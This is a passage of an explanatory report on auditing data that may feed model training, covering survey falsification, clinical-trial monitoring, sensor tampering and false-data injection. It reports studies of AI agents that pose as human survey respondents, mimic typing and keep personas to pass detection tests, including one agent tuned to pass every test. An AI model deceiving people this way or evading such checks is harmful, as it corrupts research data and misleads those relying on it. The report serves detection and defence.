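| Total more than 1.75 or 2 standard deviations above average | 3 of 3 | 2 of 95 |
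| Total more than 2.25 standard deviations above average | 1 of 3 | 2 of 95 |
| Cluster analysis, Ward's method | 3 of 3 | 2 of 95 |
| Cluster analysis, single-linkage method | 3 of 3 | 3 of 95 |

The honest interviewers who triggered alarms had done only a handful of interviews, so a few unusual respondents could distort their averages. An auditor can check these cases by calling those respondents back.

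The slightly stricter threshold is more worrying, because it missed the woman who had invented 289 interviews. Even at two standard deviations, the method sometimes missed her when a single indicator was left out. The test also included only three falsifiers, and a method that catches only half of all falsifiers would still find all three one time in eight. The researchers also knew who the falsifiers were when they tested the method.

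Schwanhäuser and colleagues conclude that durations were especially useful, but the evidence is mixed. Interview length had the largest weight when they combined all 32 indicators. However, length per question is closely correlated with interview length and had a weight almost as large in the opposite direction, so the two mostly cancel. When they tested each indicator separately, choosing the middle of rating scales separated falsifiers from honest interviewers best, and duration ranked sixth.

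On the survey's shorter questionnaire about each household, 5 of the 11 indicators pointed the wrong way, perhaps because a shorter form reveals less about interviewers' habits. An inspector's form, with one label and a photograph, reveals even less, so an auditor of labels will rely more on times and locations.

### The 85 per cent rule

A falsifier can avoid most of these signs by copying a genuine interview and changing a few answers. Most of the answers still come from one real person, so the relationships between them look right. *Don't Get Duped* (Kuriakose and Robbins, 2015) describes a program that finds such copies by comparing each respondent with every other one and recording their highest share of identical answers. If more than 5 per cent of respondents match somebody else on over 85 per cent of the questions, the survey probably contains falsified data.

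The threshold is based partly on simulation. In a survey of 100 yes-or-no questions that each split the public evenly, two people give the same answer to 50 questions on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Among 1,000 respondents, a person's closest match gives the same answer to about 66. In 100,000 simulated surveys, no two respondents matched on more than 85. Two long-running American surveys seemed to confirm this, since fewer than 0.05 per cent of their respondents exceeded the threshold.

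They then ran the program on 1,008 national surveys with more than 1.2 million observations, according to *can you trust international surveys* (2016), a blog post about the paper. Nearly one survey in five failed.

The collection included surveys by the Pew Research Center. Simmons and colleagues at Pew examined the rule and rejected it, mainly because real questions rarely split the public evenly. If 90 per cent of people give the same answer to each of 100 questions, two strangers agree on 82 of them on average, and about 18 per cent of all pairs agree on more than 85. Nearly every honest respondent in a sample of 1,000 would then have a near-duplicate.

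Simmons and colleagues repeated the simulation with questions that split the public to varying degrees. With 1,000 respondents, the typical survey had 15 per cent near-duplicates when it asked 60 questions and 91 per cent when it asked 20. They also checked four of Pew's American telephone polls, in which supervisors listened to live interviews, and found between 12 and 39 per cent near-duplicates. People who share a faith often give the same answers, too. In a large survey on religion, random samples of about 1,000 people had at most 6 per cent near-duplicates, but the figure was 39 per cent among Mormons and 1 per cent among Jews.

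The telephone polls are hard to dismiss, even though Pew had an interest in the outcome. Most of Pew's examples come from shorter questionnaires than Kuriakose and Robbins had in mind, but the best answer to that objection is a long survey from Lebanon. Although the full survey passed the 85 per cent rule, random selections of 100 or 120 of its questions still produced more near-duplicates than similar selections from an American survey. A threshold that suits one country may therefore not suit another.

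Robbins replied in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016) that 85 per cent was "not a magic number" and that a flag was a reason to investigate, not a finding of fraud. He accepted that Pew's religion survey was a false alarm. He also reported that the program had found a small group of fabricated interviews in the Arab Barometer, a survey project he directs. Another project, he said, had discovered through the program that it had published the wrong file.

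After this exchange, "one in five" can only be read as a count of surveys that deserve a closer look. The program is still useful to an auditor who sets the threshold from the data. If most interviewers in a survey have 10 per cent near-duplicates and one has 60 per cent, the questionnaire can't explain the difference, because they all used the same one. But the difference might arise because that interviewer worked in a village where everybody shares a religion. Assigning respondents to interviewers at random, where distances allow, helps rule out such explanations.

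### Comparing one site with the others

A large medical trial gathers data at dozens of hospitals that follow the same written protocol. In central statistical monitoring, a coordinating office compares each hospital's data with the other hospitals' data so that it can send people to those with unusual results. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* (Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues, 2025) reviews the tests used. Some compare averages between hospitals. Others look for blood pressures that vary too little, digits that appear too often, or measurements that rise and fall together at one hospital but not at others.

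Running hundreds of tests on every hospital produces too many results to read, so the software combines them. It takes a weighted geometric mean of the p-values, in which tests that largely repeat each other count for less. (The geometric mean of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.001 is about 0.017.) It then estimates how often chance would produce a mean that low and reports

score = −log₁₀(overall p-value)

A score above 1.3 corresponds to an overall p-value below 5 per cent. The statistical model also allows for ordinary differences between hospitals. Without this, nearly all of them would look unusual in a big enough trial.

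de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, tried this on a stroke trial with a known fraud. The trial had enrolled 7,040 patients at 60 centres between 1989 and 1995. One centre reported 438 patients, most of whom existed but never received the drugs. The analyst, who knew neither the centre nor the kind of fraud, ran 838 tests on each centre and flagged five.

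The fraudulent centre ranked second, with a score of 4.14. Its patients had reported no minor side effects, their pulse and blood pressure varied little, and they had followed their pill schedule unusually closely. The trial's investigators had eventually found that the centre's blood samples were mixtures of blood from a few people.

The top-ranked centre had done nothing wrong, but its patients were older and sicker than those at the other centres. An inspector whose district has the oldest factories would probably stand out for the same reason. The remaining three centres scored between 1.46 and 1.55, and with 60 centres and a 5 per cent threshold, chance alone should flag about three.

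The software could have flagged the fraudulent centre in May 1991, when a quarter of the centre's data was in. The trial's organisers began a detailed statistical review in June 1992 and confirmed the fraud a year later. The software might have saved less time in practice, because the test used data that others had already cleaned. Most of the researchers work for the company that sells the software.

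Statistical checks did less well in a test with planted fraud. Specialists in lung disease invented data for 43 patients at 7 of the 178 sites in a trial, and a team of statisticians and clinicians tried to identify those sites. With the full data, the team flagged 45 sites, including six of the seven. The other 39 were false alarms, a rate of 23 per cent among the 171 sites without planted data, unless some of them had real problems. Visiting 45 sites at random would have found about two of the seven, so the checks found roughly three times as many. When the team used a version of the trial with about 60 sites and less data, it found only three of the seven.

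Like the comparison of weather stations, all these methods fail if everyone changes procedure together. De Viron and colleagues say their method can miss problems once they affect more than about 20 per cent of the data. If a contractor told every inspector to label from the hotel, the auditor would not notice until they repeated some of the visits.

### Workers who use language models

Workers can use a language model to produce fluent text without doing the task. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early estimate of how common this was. In June 2023, they paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar per summary to condense medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on ChatGPT summaries and on summaries people had written before such models were common, then applied it to the 46 new summaries. It classified 21 as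 model-written at an ordinary threshold and 15 at a very strict one, giving the published range of 33 to 46 per cent.

The team also logged keystrokes without giving them to the classifier. At the strict threshold, the classifier classified all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting as human-written. This is reassuring but not much evidence, because the sample was small and summarising suits models unusually well.

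Nobody had told those workers not to use a model, so using one may not have broken a rule. Contractors that sell training data have little reason to publish what happens when a rule does exist. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest controlled evidence, from a second experiment that gave the same task to 720 workers on Prolific, a platform used mainly for research. The experiment explicitly asked some workers not to use language models. It also made using one harder for some by showing the abstract as an image or blocking copying and pasting.

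| | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Copy and paste blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Direct request not to use a model | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The figures are the estimated shares of summaries that came from a model. The request alone lowered the share only slightly, and the drop could be due to chance. About a quarter of the workers apparently ignored the request. Combining the request with an obstacle cut model use by nearly half.

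Asking workers afterwards helped even less. The team identified 31 who had almost certainly used a model, based on impossibly fast completion times or leftover text pasted from the ChatGPT page, but only 11 admitted it. A supplier's report that its annotators say they worked unaided is therefore poor evidence.

Workers who received the direct request wrote summaries with fewer of the important keywords, even among the summaries that the classifier labelled human-written. Blocking paste removes one of the best clues that a worker used a model, so an auditor may learn more by allowing paste and logging it. In an earlier round on Prolific, the classifier attributed 55 per cent of summaries to a model when the worker had copied text, and 9 per cent when the worker had not.

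More recent work supports logging. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), an experiment with 250 participants on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, found that copying and pasting was a relatively reliable sign of model use, but it isn't proof. In a pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, and some may have been translating text or moving a draft from another window.

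### Automated respondents

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that completes whole surveys, so a worker no longer has to paste anything. It starts with details of an invented person, including age, income and education, and keeps a record of every answer it has given. It waits as long as that person would need to read the page, then types one key at a time with occasional mistakes.

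The program passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions that catch people who are not reading. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. It also adjusted its answers to fit the education level of the person it was posing as. It got 95.5 per cent of American state capitals right when posing as someone with a postgraduate degree, and 30 per cent when posing as someone who had not finished high school.

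Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey is much easier than maintaining an account on a survey platform. Prolific and similar companies check identities and devices and track each account's behaviour over time, and Westwood did not test his program against those controls. He also withheld its code. One of the critics works for Prolific, another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, but their distinction is real. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* gives an older explanation for strange answers, describing research in which apparent bots turned out to be people abroad, with little English, who filled in surveys for money.

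Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, supplied some of the missing evidence in October. They gave twelve detection tests to 211 people in person, so that they knew the false alarm rate, and to a range of AI agents. Some of the tests turned out to be useless because people failed them too. Five worked well:

- **Typing.** The survey page looks for typing that is too fast or too even, or for unusual pasting.
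- **Questions that are too hard.** A model can answer them, but hardly any person can.
- **Hidden instructions.** Transparent text, which people can't see, asks for an unlikely answer. One test uses a multiple-choice question and another a written answer.
- **reCAPTCHA.** Google's service scores how human the visitor's behaviour looks.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the survey on seven platforms, with between 76 and 205 respondents on each.

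| Who answered | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |
| Commercial agents with short instructions | 100% |
| Agents whose designers did not know the tests | 100% |
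| An agent whose designer knew the tests | 0% (without reCAPTCHA) |

An auditor can estimate the share of agents on a platform by adjusting its failure rate for the rate at which people fail. If every agent and 2.4 per cent of people fail, the share of agents on Mechanical Turk is (41.0 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4), or about 40 per cent, and the share on Prolific is about 4 per cent. Some of the failures probably came from people who broke the survey's rules in other ways, such as looking up answers.

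The designer of the last agent in the table could test it against the survey repeatedly, and the final version never failed. Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone would use it for profit, since it took 22.5 minutes where people took about 8, and cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1. Using such an agent to produce training data could be profitable, though, because a contractor may pay an expert $50 for a single annotation. Auditors should change their tests often and not describe them to the contractor, so that it is harder to build an agent that passes them.

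Auditors can detect AI-assisted survey responses more reliably from how respondents behave while answering than from the text of their answers. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that text detectors easily recognised simple uses of a model but did little better than guessing when an AI agent kept up a consistent persona. Combining several behavioural clues raised the average AUROC by 0.14 over the best text detector. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random AI response as more suspicious than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Targeted instructions to the agent could still remove individual clues.

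None of this work deals well with a person who asks a model for the answer and then enters it by hand. Zhang and colleagues call that a separate problem. It may be the main problem for annotation, because an annotator who clicks "working" or "not working" leaves no typing to analyse.

An auditor can check whether annotators repeat a model's mistakes. Veselovsky and colleagues found that summaries from models resembled each other much more than summaries from people did, and labels from the same model should also share errors. Suppose the auditor runs 1,000 items through a popular model and an expert finds that 40 of its labels are wrong. If most annotators give the model's wrong label on about 8 of those 40 items and one annotator gives it on 35, that annotator probably used the model. The auditor needs to replace the 40 items whenever a new model comes out, since it will make different mistakes.

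## How can a compromised sensor be detected?

Unlike inspectors and annotators, who leave traces of how they worked, a thermometer produces only readings. These can be misleading even when its software and wiring are intact. In April 2026, French police began investigating a possible example at an automatic station run by the weather service Météo-France at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris.

On 6 April, after temperatures had averaged 18°C all afternoon, the reading jumped to 22°C around 7 p.m. and then fell back (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*). On 15 April, the temperature peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and dropped to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes (Insurance Journal, *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets*, 2026). Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist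 whose firm certifies weather insurance at the airport, told the journal that humidity dropped sharply at about the same time.

Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, used this station to settle bets on Paris's daily high temperature. Bets for the two days totalled about $1.4 million. One trader bet $119 that the temperature would pass 18°C on 15 April and made $21,398 in profit, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). For 6 April, Kennedy and colleagues report that one user won $14,000, while Mealha, in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*, gives a profit of almost €30,000.

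The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other weather station in the area had recorded the spike. Météo-France examined the data, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data processing system. The agency told DL News that the complaint was based partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments".

Nobody has publicly shown who tampered with the station, how they did it, or whether the winning traders were involved. The popular explanation, a battery-powered hairdryer, began as speculation on internet forums. On 14 May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still called the case "potential sabotage", and none of these reports mentions an arrest or a charge. In July, France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket (Mamudi, 2026, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*), but that order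 does not establish what happened to the thermometer.

The drop in humidity suggests that the air around the sensor really did warm. Warming air from 16.9°C to 21.9°C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, for example from 60 per cent to 44. Someone who typed in a false temperature would have left the humidity unchanged, unless they thought to alter it too. A gust of warm, dry air would also lower the humidity, but other stations would probably have recorded it.

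There is no report of a model trained on these readings. The case matters to an auditor because the thermometer may have worked perfectly. If somebody heated the air around it, that air really was at 21.9°C. The damage to a training set would depend on which figures the developer took from the record. The highest temperature for 15 April would be about 3°C too high, but an extra 2.5°C for half an hour would raise the daily average by only 0.05°C.

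### Comparing each reading with an estimate

Power companies have long had to find bad meters among thousands of good ones. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the usual method, which starts from the equation

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x the unknown quantities and e the measurement errors. H is a table of numbers that gives each reading as a combination of the unknowns. For three thermometers in the same field, x is a single number, the true temperature, and H is a column of three ones.

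A program first finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, giving more weight to the more precise sensors:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W holds the weights, which are 1/σ² for a sensor whose errors have standard deviation σ. With three equally precise thermometers, this formula reduces to the ordinary average. The program then computes the residuals, r = z − Hx̂, and adds up their weighted squares:

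J = r₁²/σ₁² + r₂²/σ₂² + r₃²/σ₃²

It raises an alarm when J is too large to be likely by chance. If the errors are normally distributed, J follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of readings minus the number of unknowns, here 3 − 1 = 2. The threshold for a false alarm rate α is then −2 ln(α). With a check every minute, a rate of 5 per cent gives a threshold of 6.0 and an average of 72 false alarms a day. A rate of one in a million gives a threshold of 27.6 and about one false alarm every two years.

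Suppose each thermometer has a standard deviation of 0.2°C. The readings below are invented.

| What somebody heats by 5°C | A | B | C | Estimate | Residuals | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.9 | −0.1, 0.2, 0.0 | 1.2 |
| C | 16.8 | 17.1 | 21.9 | 18.6 | −1.8, −1.5, 3.3 | 410 |
| B and C | 16.8 | 22.1 | 21.9 | 20.3 | −3.5, 1.8, 1.6 | 451 |
| All three | 21.8 | 22.1 | 21.9 | 21.9 | −0.1, 0.2, 0.0 | 1.2 |

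With only C heated, J is far above 27.6. C pulls the estimate up, so A and B also have large residuals, but C's is the largest. The usual next step is to remove the sensor with the largest residual and repeat the test. A and B then agree on about 17.0, and the alarm stops.

Small changes are harder to catch. Heating one thermometer by d degrees adds about 17d² to J, so a rise of less than about 1.3°C would often go undetected even with the stricter threshold. A rise that small may be enough for someone who has bet on a whole number of degrees.

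The thermometers also need to be far enough apart. If all three hang in the same shelter, one hairdryer can heat them all and produce the readings in the last row of the table. But if they are kilometres apart, real differences in the weather enlarge σ and hide small amounts of tampering. The climatologists' pairwise algorithm has the same problem, but it can use months of data to distinguish a lasting step from the noise, whereas the spike in Paris lasted minutes.

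### False readings that agree with each other

In the last row of the table, J is exactly what it was before anybody heated anything. Liu and colleagues proved that this holds in general. Suppose an attacker picks any false change c in the unknowns and adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large c is.

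The attacker often needs to control only some of the sensors. Suppose two ducts in the factory carry 30,000 and 20,000 cubic metres of gas an hour into one chimney, where a third meter reads 50,000. If the manager lowers only the first duct's reading, to 20,000, the duct readings no longer add up to the chimney's. Lowering the chimney's reading to 40,000 as well makes them match again. According to a theorem in the same paper, an attacker can always find a change that keeps the readings consistent if they control more meters than the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. Here there are three readings and two unknowns (the flows in the two ducts), so any two meters are enough.

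In a real grid, each meter's reading depends on only a few nearby unknowns, which helps the attacker. Liu and colleagues tried the attack on a standard simulated grid with 1,122 meters. In most cases, the attacker had to compromise only 10 meters to put a chosen error into one unknown.

The attack is difficult in practice because the attacker has to know H, which changes whenever the company takes a line out of service, and has to reach meters that are often inside guarded substations. Liu and colleagues also used a simplified, linear model of the grid, and they acknowledge that the attack may have limited effect on large real systems. However, a more accurate grid model does not remove the weakness in residual tests. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) uses the full nonlinear equations for alternating current and still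 constructs false readings that residual tests can fail to distinguish from normal ones.

An auditor can make coordinated tampering harder by choosing sensors so that no single person can alter all of them. If three analysers send their signals through one data logger, a single line of code in the logger could lower all three readings. It would be better if different organisations owned the instruments and each instrument had its own connection. Even one reading outside the attacker's control can expose an inconsistency. If the regulator owns the chimney meter in the example, the manager can keep the readings consistent only by moving gas from one duct's record to the other's, which leaves the total correct.

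### How many sensors it takes

When B and C are both 5°C too warm, J is 451, so the alarm sounds. But A, the only accurate thermometer, now has the largest residual. The program removes A and, because B and C agree closely, reports 22.0°C. A median would also fail here, although it would have been right to within the normal error when only C was hot.

The more attacker-controlled sensors an auditor wants to tolerate, the more sensors the auditor needs measuring the same quantity.

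If an attacker can corrupt q of the sensors measuring the same temperature, the auditor needs at least q + 1 sensors to notice that something is wrong, because then at least one sound reading disagrees with the false ones. The auditor needs at least 2q + 1 to work out *which* sensors are wrong. With only 2q sensors and a true temperature of 17, the attacker can make half of them read 22. The readings would be the same if the true temperature were 22 and the attacker had cooled the other half, so no calculation can tell the two cases apart. One more sound sensor gives the true value a majority.

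| Bad sensors | Needed to detect | Needed to identify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 |

Control engineers have a more general version of these requirements for sensors that measure different things. *On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) shows that detecting any attack on q sensors requires that the remaining sensors still determine the unknowns after any q are removed. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) states that recovering the true values exactly requires the same after any 2q are removed. For thermometers in one field, one remaining thermometer is enough to determine the temperature, so detection requires q + 1 thermometers and recovery requires 2q + 1, as above.

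These counts assume perfect sensors. With noise, an auditor can only limit how much tampering goes undetected. Lee and colleagues prove such a limit for noise that never exceeds a known size. Applied to three thermometers with errors of at most half a degree, their test raises an alarm when any residual exceeds 0.87°C. If there is no alarm and at most one thermometer is bad, the tampering is below 2.7°C and the average is within 1.4°C of the truth. These limits are for the worst case, and the test would usually catch smaller tampering.

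An auditor may need fewer good sensors if the bad ones do not cooperate. Suppose three of five thermometers break and read 9, 14 and 31, while the other two read 17. The auditor can pick 17 because it is the only value that appears twice. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) turns this idea into a theorem that requires less redundancy than the 2q condition, but the method fails if the attacker can make enough false values agree.

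Most of the chimneys the regulator monitors have one analyser, and installing three at each of 300 factories may be too expensive. A portable second analyser would at least detect one bad instrument while it is on site. The auditor can then find out which of the two is wrong by testing both with a gas of known concentration, which takes the place of the third sensor.

### Making the sensor respond

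An attacker who can replace a sensor's signal may play back old readings. These are convincing because they are real, so they have the right noise, daily cycle and relations between sensors. Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and was discovered in 2010, recorded normal readings and showed them to the operators during the attack.

An active check exposes a recording by changing something the sensor should react to. The auditor might put a small heater near the thermometer and switch it on and off in a secret random pattern. The pattern appears in live readings but not in a recording made earlier. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed this method in 2009 in control engineering, where the added signal is called a physical watermark. The random number in device attestation guards against replay in the same way.

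The signal can be much smaller than the noise. Let s be +1 in minutes when the heater is on and −1 when it is off, and suppose that the heater moves the reading by 0.1°C either way. The auditor multiplies each minute's deviation from the expected temperature by s and takes the average:

average of (s × deviation) ≈ 0.1 for live readings, 0 for a recording

With independent noise of 0.2°C, the average of n readings has a standard error of 0.2/√n. At one reading a minute, this falls to 0.017°C after 144 minutes. A threshold of 0.05°C is then three standard errors from both 0 and 0.1°C, and the chance of either mistake is about one in 700. A stronger heater that moved the reading by 0.5°C would need only six minutes but would disturb the data more. The auditor knows the heating pattern and can subtract it from the data afterwards.

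An auditor can test the factory's analyser with a disturbance of known size, which can reveal more than whether the readings are a replayed recording. For example, the auditor could release enough nitrogen oxide into the gas at the probe to raise the concentration by 30 milligrams per cubic metre for ten minutes.

| Why April's readings average 50 | Reading before | Reading during the release | Rise |
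|---|---|---|---|
| The process became cleaner | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Someone lowered the coefficient by a sixth | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Clean air leaks into the sampling tube | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Someone plays back a recording | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The April file alone could not show whether the process had become cleaner or the coefficient had been lowered, but the size of the rise does. This check is also harder to cheat than one that uses ordinary test gas. The analyser in Shenzhen chose between its two coefficients by the oxygen level, and adding a little nitrogen oxide to ordinary chimney gas hardly changes that level, so it is unlikely to make the analyser switch coefficients.

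The check only covers the path from the point of release to the recorded number. If the auditor adds a harmless dye to the bucket that the meat-processing company hid in its wastewater outlet, the sampler will pick it up and pass, so the dye has to go into the sewage upstream of the bucket. A heated thermometer would also pass, since it still responds to the auditor's heater. An attacker who can see the disturbance as it happens could add the right response to a false signal, so the pattern needs to stay secret and the release should be hard to observe.

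### Days when nobody measures

A calibration visit is also an active check, and its value depends on whether the factory knows the date. The best evidence on predictable schedules comes from the United States, where many air-quality monitors run only once every six days, on a published calendar. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses satellite data to compare air quality in monitored areas between days when the monitors ran and days when they did not.

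The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. Zou found that polluters briefly reduced their emissions on monitored days, especially during high-pollution periods when a city risked violating the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments took part.

The six-day schedule makes this a good natural experiment because the monitors run once on each day of the week over 42 days, so a difference between weekdays and weekends can't explain the gap. Resources' *Satellites Can Supplement the Clean Air Act's Land-Based Air Monitoring Network* reports that, in a 2018 version of the study, the effect persisted after correcting for weekends and holidays. According to the American Economic Association, the places with the largest gaps also tended to have wood-product manufacturing and mining, which fits the idea that particular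 industries adjust their output. Errors in the satellite data are an unlikely explanation, since they have no obvious reason to follow a six-day cycle.

A model trained on the monitored days in this study would learn that the air was cleaner than it was, even if every monitor was accurate, every record was correctly signed, and nobody falsified a reading. Residual tests and active checks would not detect this bias, because the sensors would be working correctly.

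Choosing the days at random prevents the manager from timing the cheating around visits. Suppose the auditor has a one in thirty chance of visiting each day, independently of earlier visits, which averages about one visit a month. A manager who cheats for 90 days then has only about a 5 per cent chance of avoiding a visit ((29/30)⁹⁰ ≈ 0.05). A rule against visiting twice within a fortnight would give the manager two safe weeks after each visit.

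An audit must remain a surprise until the measurement, because someone can restore an altered coefficient while the auditor signs in at the gate. A remote command that feeds in test gas without warning, or a log of settings that the factory cannot edit, would avoid this problem. For air quality, cheaper sensors that run every day might be better than excellent ones that run on a known day, if somebody regularly checks the cheaper sensors.

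### An attacker who knows the defence

Most detection methods appear to work well against an attacker who doesn't know about them. Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation*, tested theirs against both uninformed and well-informed attackers. They simulated a moving vehicle and up to 50 sensors that each reported the vehicle's position with some noise. The attacker controlled as many as 40 of the sensors and could make them report anything.

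A common approach trains a neural network on normal data and flags whatever looks abnormal. Fang and colleagues point out that an attacker can defeat it by substituting another perfectly normal journey. Shifting the whole journey by several kilometres, for example, leaves its shape unchanged. They therefore added a check on whether each sensor follows the *actual* journey:

1. A model predicts the next reading from earlier readings that passed the check.
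2. The program subtracts this prediction from each sensor's new reading.
3. It discards any sensor whose difference lies outside the range that contained 99.9 per cent of differences in clean training data.
4. It estimates the position from the remaining sensors.

In the tests with an ignorant attacker, each compromised sensor reported a different false journey chosen at random. To the precision that Fang and colleagues report, the program's error matched that of an ideal estimator that ignored exactly the compromised sensors, even when 40 of the 50 sensors were compromised.

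This is consistent with the 2q + 1 rule, under which at most 24 of 50 sensors can be bad, because the rule applies to an auditor who has only the current readings. The program also had clean training data and a prediction based on the recent past, and the false journeys in these tests did not agree with each other. An auditor who is unsure whether the early data were clean doesn't have that advantage.

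An informed attacker places the false readings just inside the accepted range, all on the same side. With 40 bad sensors chosen to do the most damage, the error was nearly four times that of the ideal estimator. Fang and colleagues then added another check, which discards the excess when too many sensors have nearly the same difference, and it stopped that attack almost completely. An attacker who knows about the new check can spread out the false readings so that no part of the range becomes too crowded.

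The table gives the error under the worst attack on each version of the defence, in units of 0.00001 on the study's normalised scale. The percentages are the share of clean data each check was set to accept, so lower percentages are stricter.

| Defence | No attack | 20 of 50 sensors bad | 40 of 50 sensors bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range check only, 99.9% | 2.3 | 40.9 | 83.4 |
| Range check 80%, crowding check 80% | 4.2 | 25.6 | 44.7 |
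| Range check 80%, crowding check 60% | 5.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| Range check 80%, crowding check 40% | 7.1 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

The strictest version cut the worst error by a factor of nine, but it discarded so many sound readings that it tripled the error when nobody was attacking. An auditor who used it would have to accept that larger error every day to guard against an attack that may never come. That could be worthwhile for a single measurement on which a large sum of money depends, but a milder setting would probably be enough for most training data.

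An attacker can also shift the prediction slowly by always pushing readings in the same direction, because accepted false readings feed into the next prediction. With the 60 per cent setting and 40 bad sensors, the error grew from 18.6 after 150 readings to 60 after 300,000, which would take about seven months at one reading a minute. Occasionally comparing the sensors with an outside reference would reset the prediction.

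All these results come from simulated journeys with a known kind of noise. A factory's emissions can jump when the furnace starts, which makes them harder to predict than a vehicle's position. When predictions are less accurate, a compromised sensor can falsify its readings by a larger amount without being detected.

### Fault or attack?

Fang and colleagues call a sensor "attacked" whether it is broken or compromised, because their program discards both. The distinction doesn't matter for a single reading, but it does for everything else that came from the same source. A clogged probe spoils the readings from one analyser, while a manager who altered one analyser may have altered others and signed the maintenance records too.

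The timing of bad readings can help distinguish tampering from faults. Suppose faults are 20 times as common as tampering among the regulator's analysers, and one analyser has read low six times, each time during the busiest quarter of the factory's working hours. If faults are equally likely however hard the factory is working, the chance of this pattern is (1/4)⁶, or about 1 in 4,100. If someone is hiding high emissions, the chance is close to 1. The odds therefore move from 20 to 1 against tampering to about 200 to 1 in favour.

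This calculation is easy to get wrong because production also affects how likely faults are. Heavy use brings more dust and moisture into the probe, which can clog it at the times when a manager would want low readings. If a fault had a three-in-four chance of occurring in the busy hours, the probability of all six occasions falling in those hours would be 18 per cent, and a fault would remain the better explanation.

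A winning bet is also weaker evidence of tampering than it seems. The $119 bet on the Paris temperature paid about 180 to 1, but an honest gambler who often backs long shots will sometimes win at those odds. The size of the bet, 20 times the trader's usual according to NPR, is more suspicious, and so is the similar spike at the station nine days earlier. Even so, the trader might have noticed that the thermometer was faulty and bet on it without tampering with it.

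Physical tests can narrow down the cause. The auditor can swap the suspect sensor with a reliable one from another site. If the low readings stay at the factory, the auditor should check the sampling tube, the wiring and the air around the inlet. If they move with the sensor, the cause is inside it, either a worn part or an altered setting. A laboratory test can then show whether a worn part explains the size of the error.

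An auditor usually needs evidence from outside the data to show that someone tampered with a sensor on purpose. A broken seal, scorch marks on a shelter or a resistor added to the wiring cannot come from ordinary wear. An access log can identify the account that changed a coefficient, and video can show who was at the keyboard. The settings history of the building-materials company in the Shenzhen slides contained eight changes to the same coefficient, which no fault would produce. At Charles de Gaulle, the weather service inspected the instrument before going to the police.

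Technicians who clean a probe or reset an analyser as soon as it gives odd readings may destroy the only evidence of what happened. The agreement with the factory should therefore require them to photograph the instrument, save its settings and keep any part they replace. In Paris, members of the weather association Infoclimat had flagged the first spike by about 9:30 the same evening, but Polymarket was still using the station's readings to settle bets when the temperature jumped again on 15 April. Polymarket later switched to a sensor at another airport, Le Bourget, so the bets still depended on a single station.

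## How can a compromised web crawl or automated feed be detected?

An auditor usually lacks the access needed to test the computers behind a website or weather service with a known input, as they could test a factory's gas analyser with a known gas. The owners of these services can change what they send at any moment, often for good reasons. The auditor therefore has to compare the data that arrive with earlier data, or with what another visitor receives at the same time.

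### Pictures that change after someone lists them

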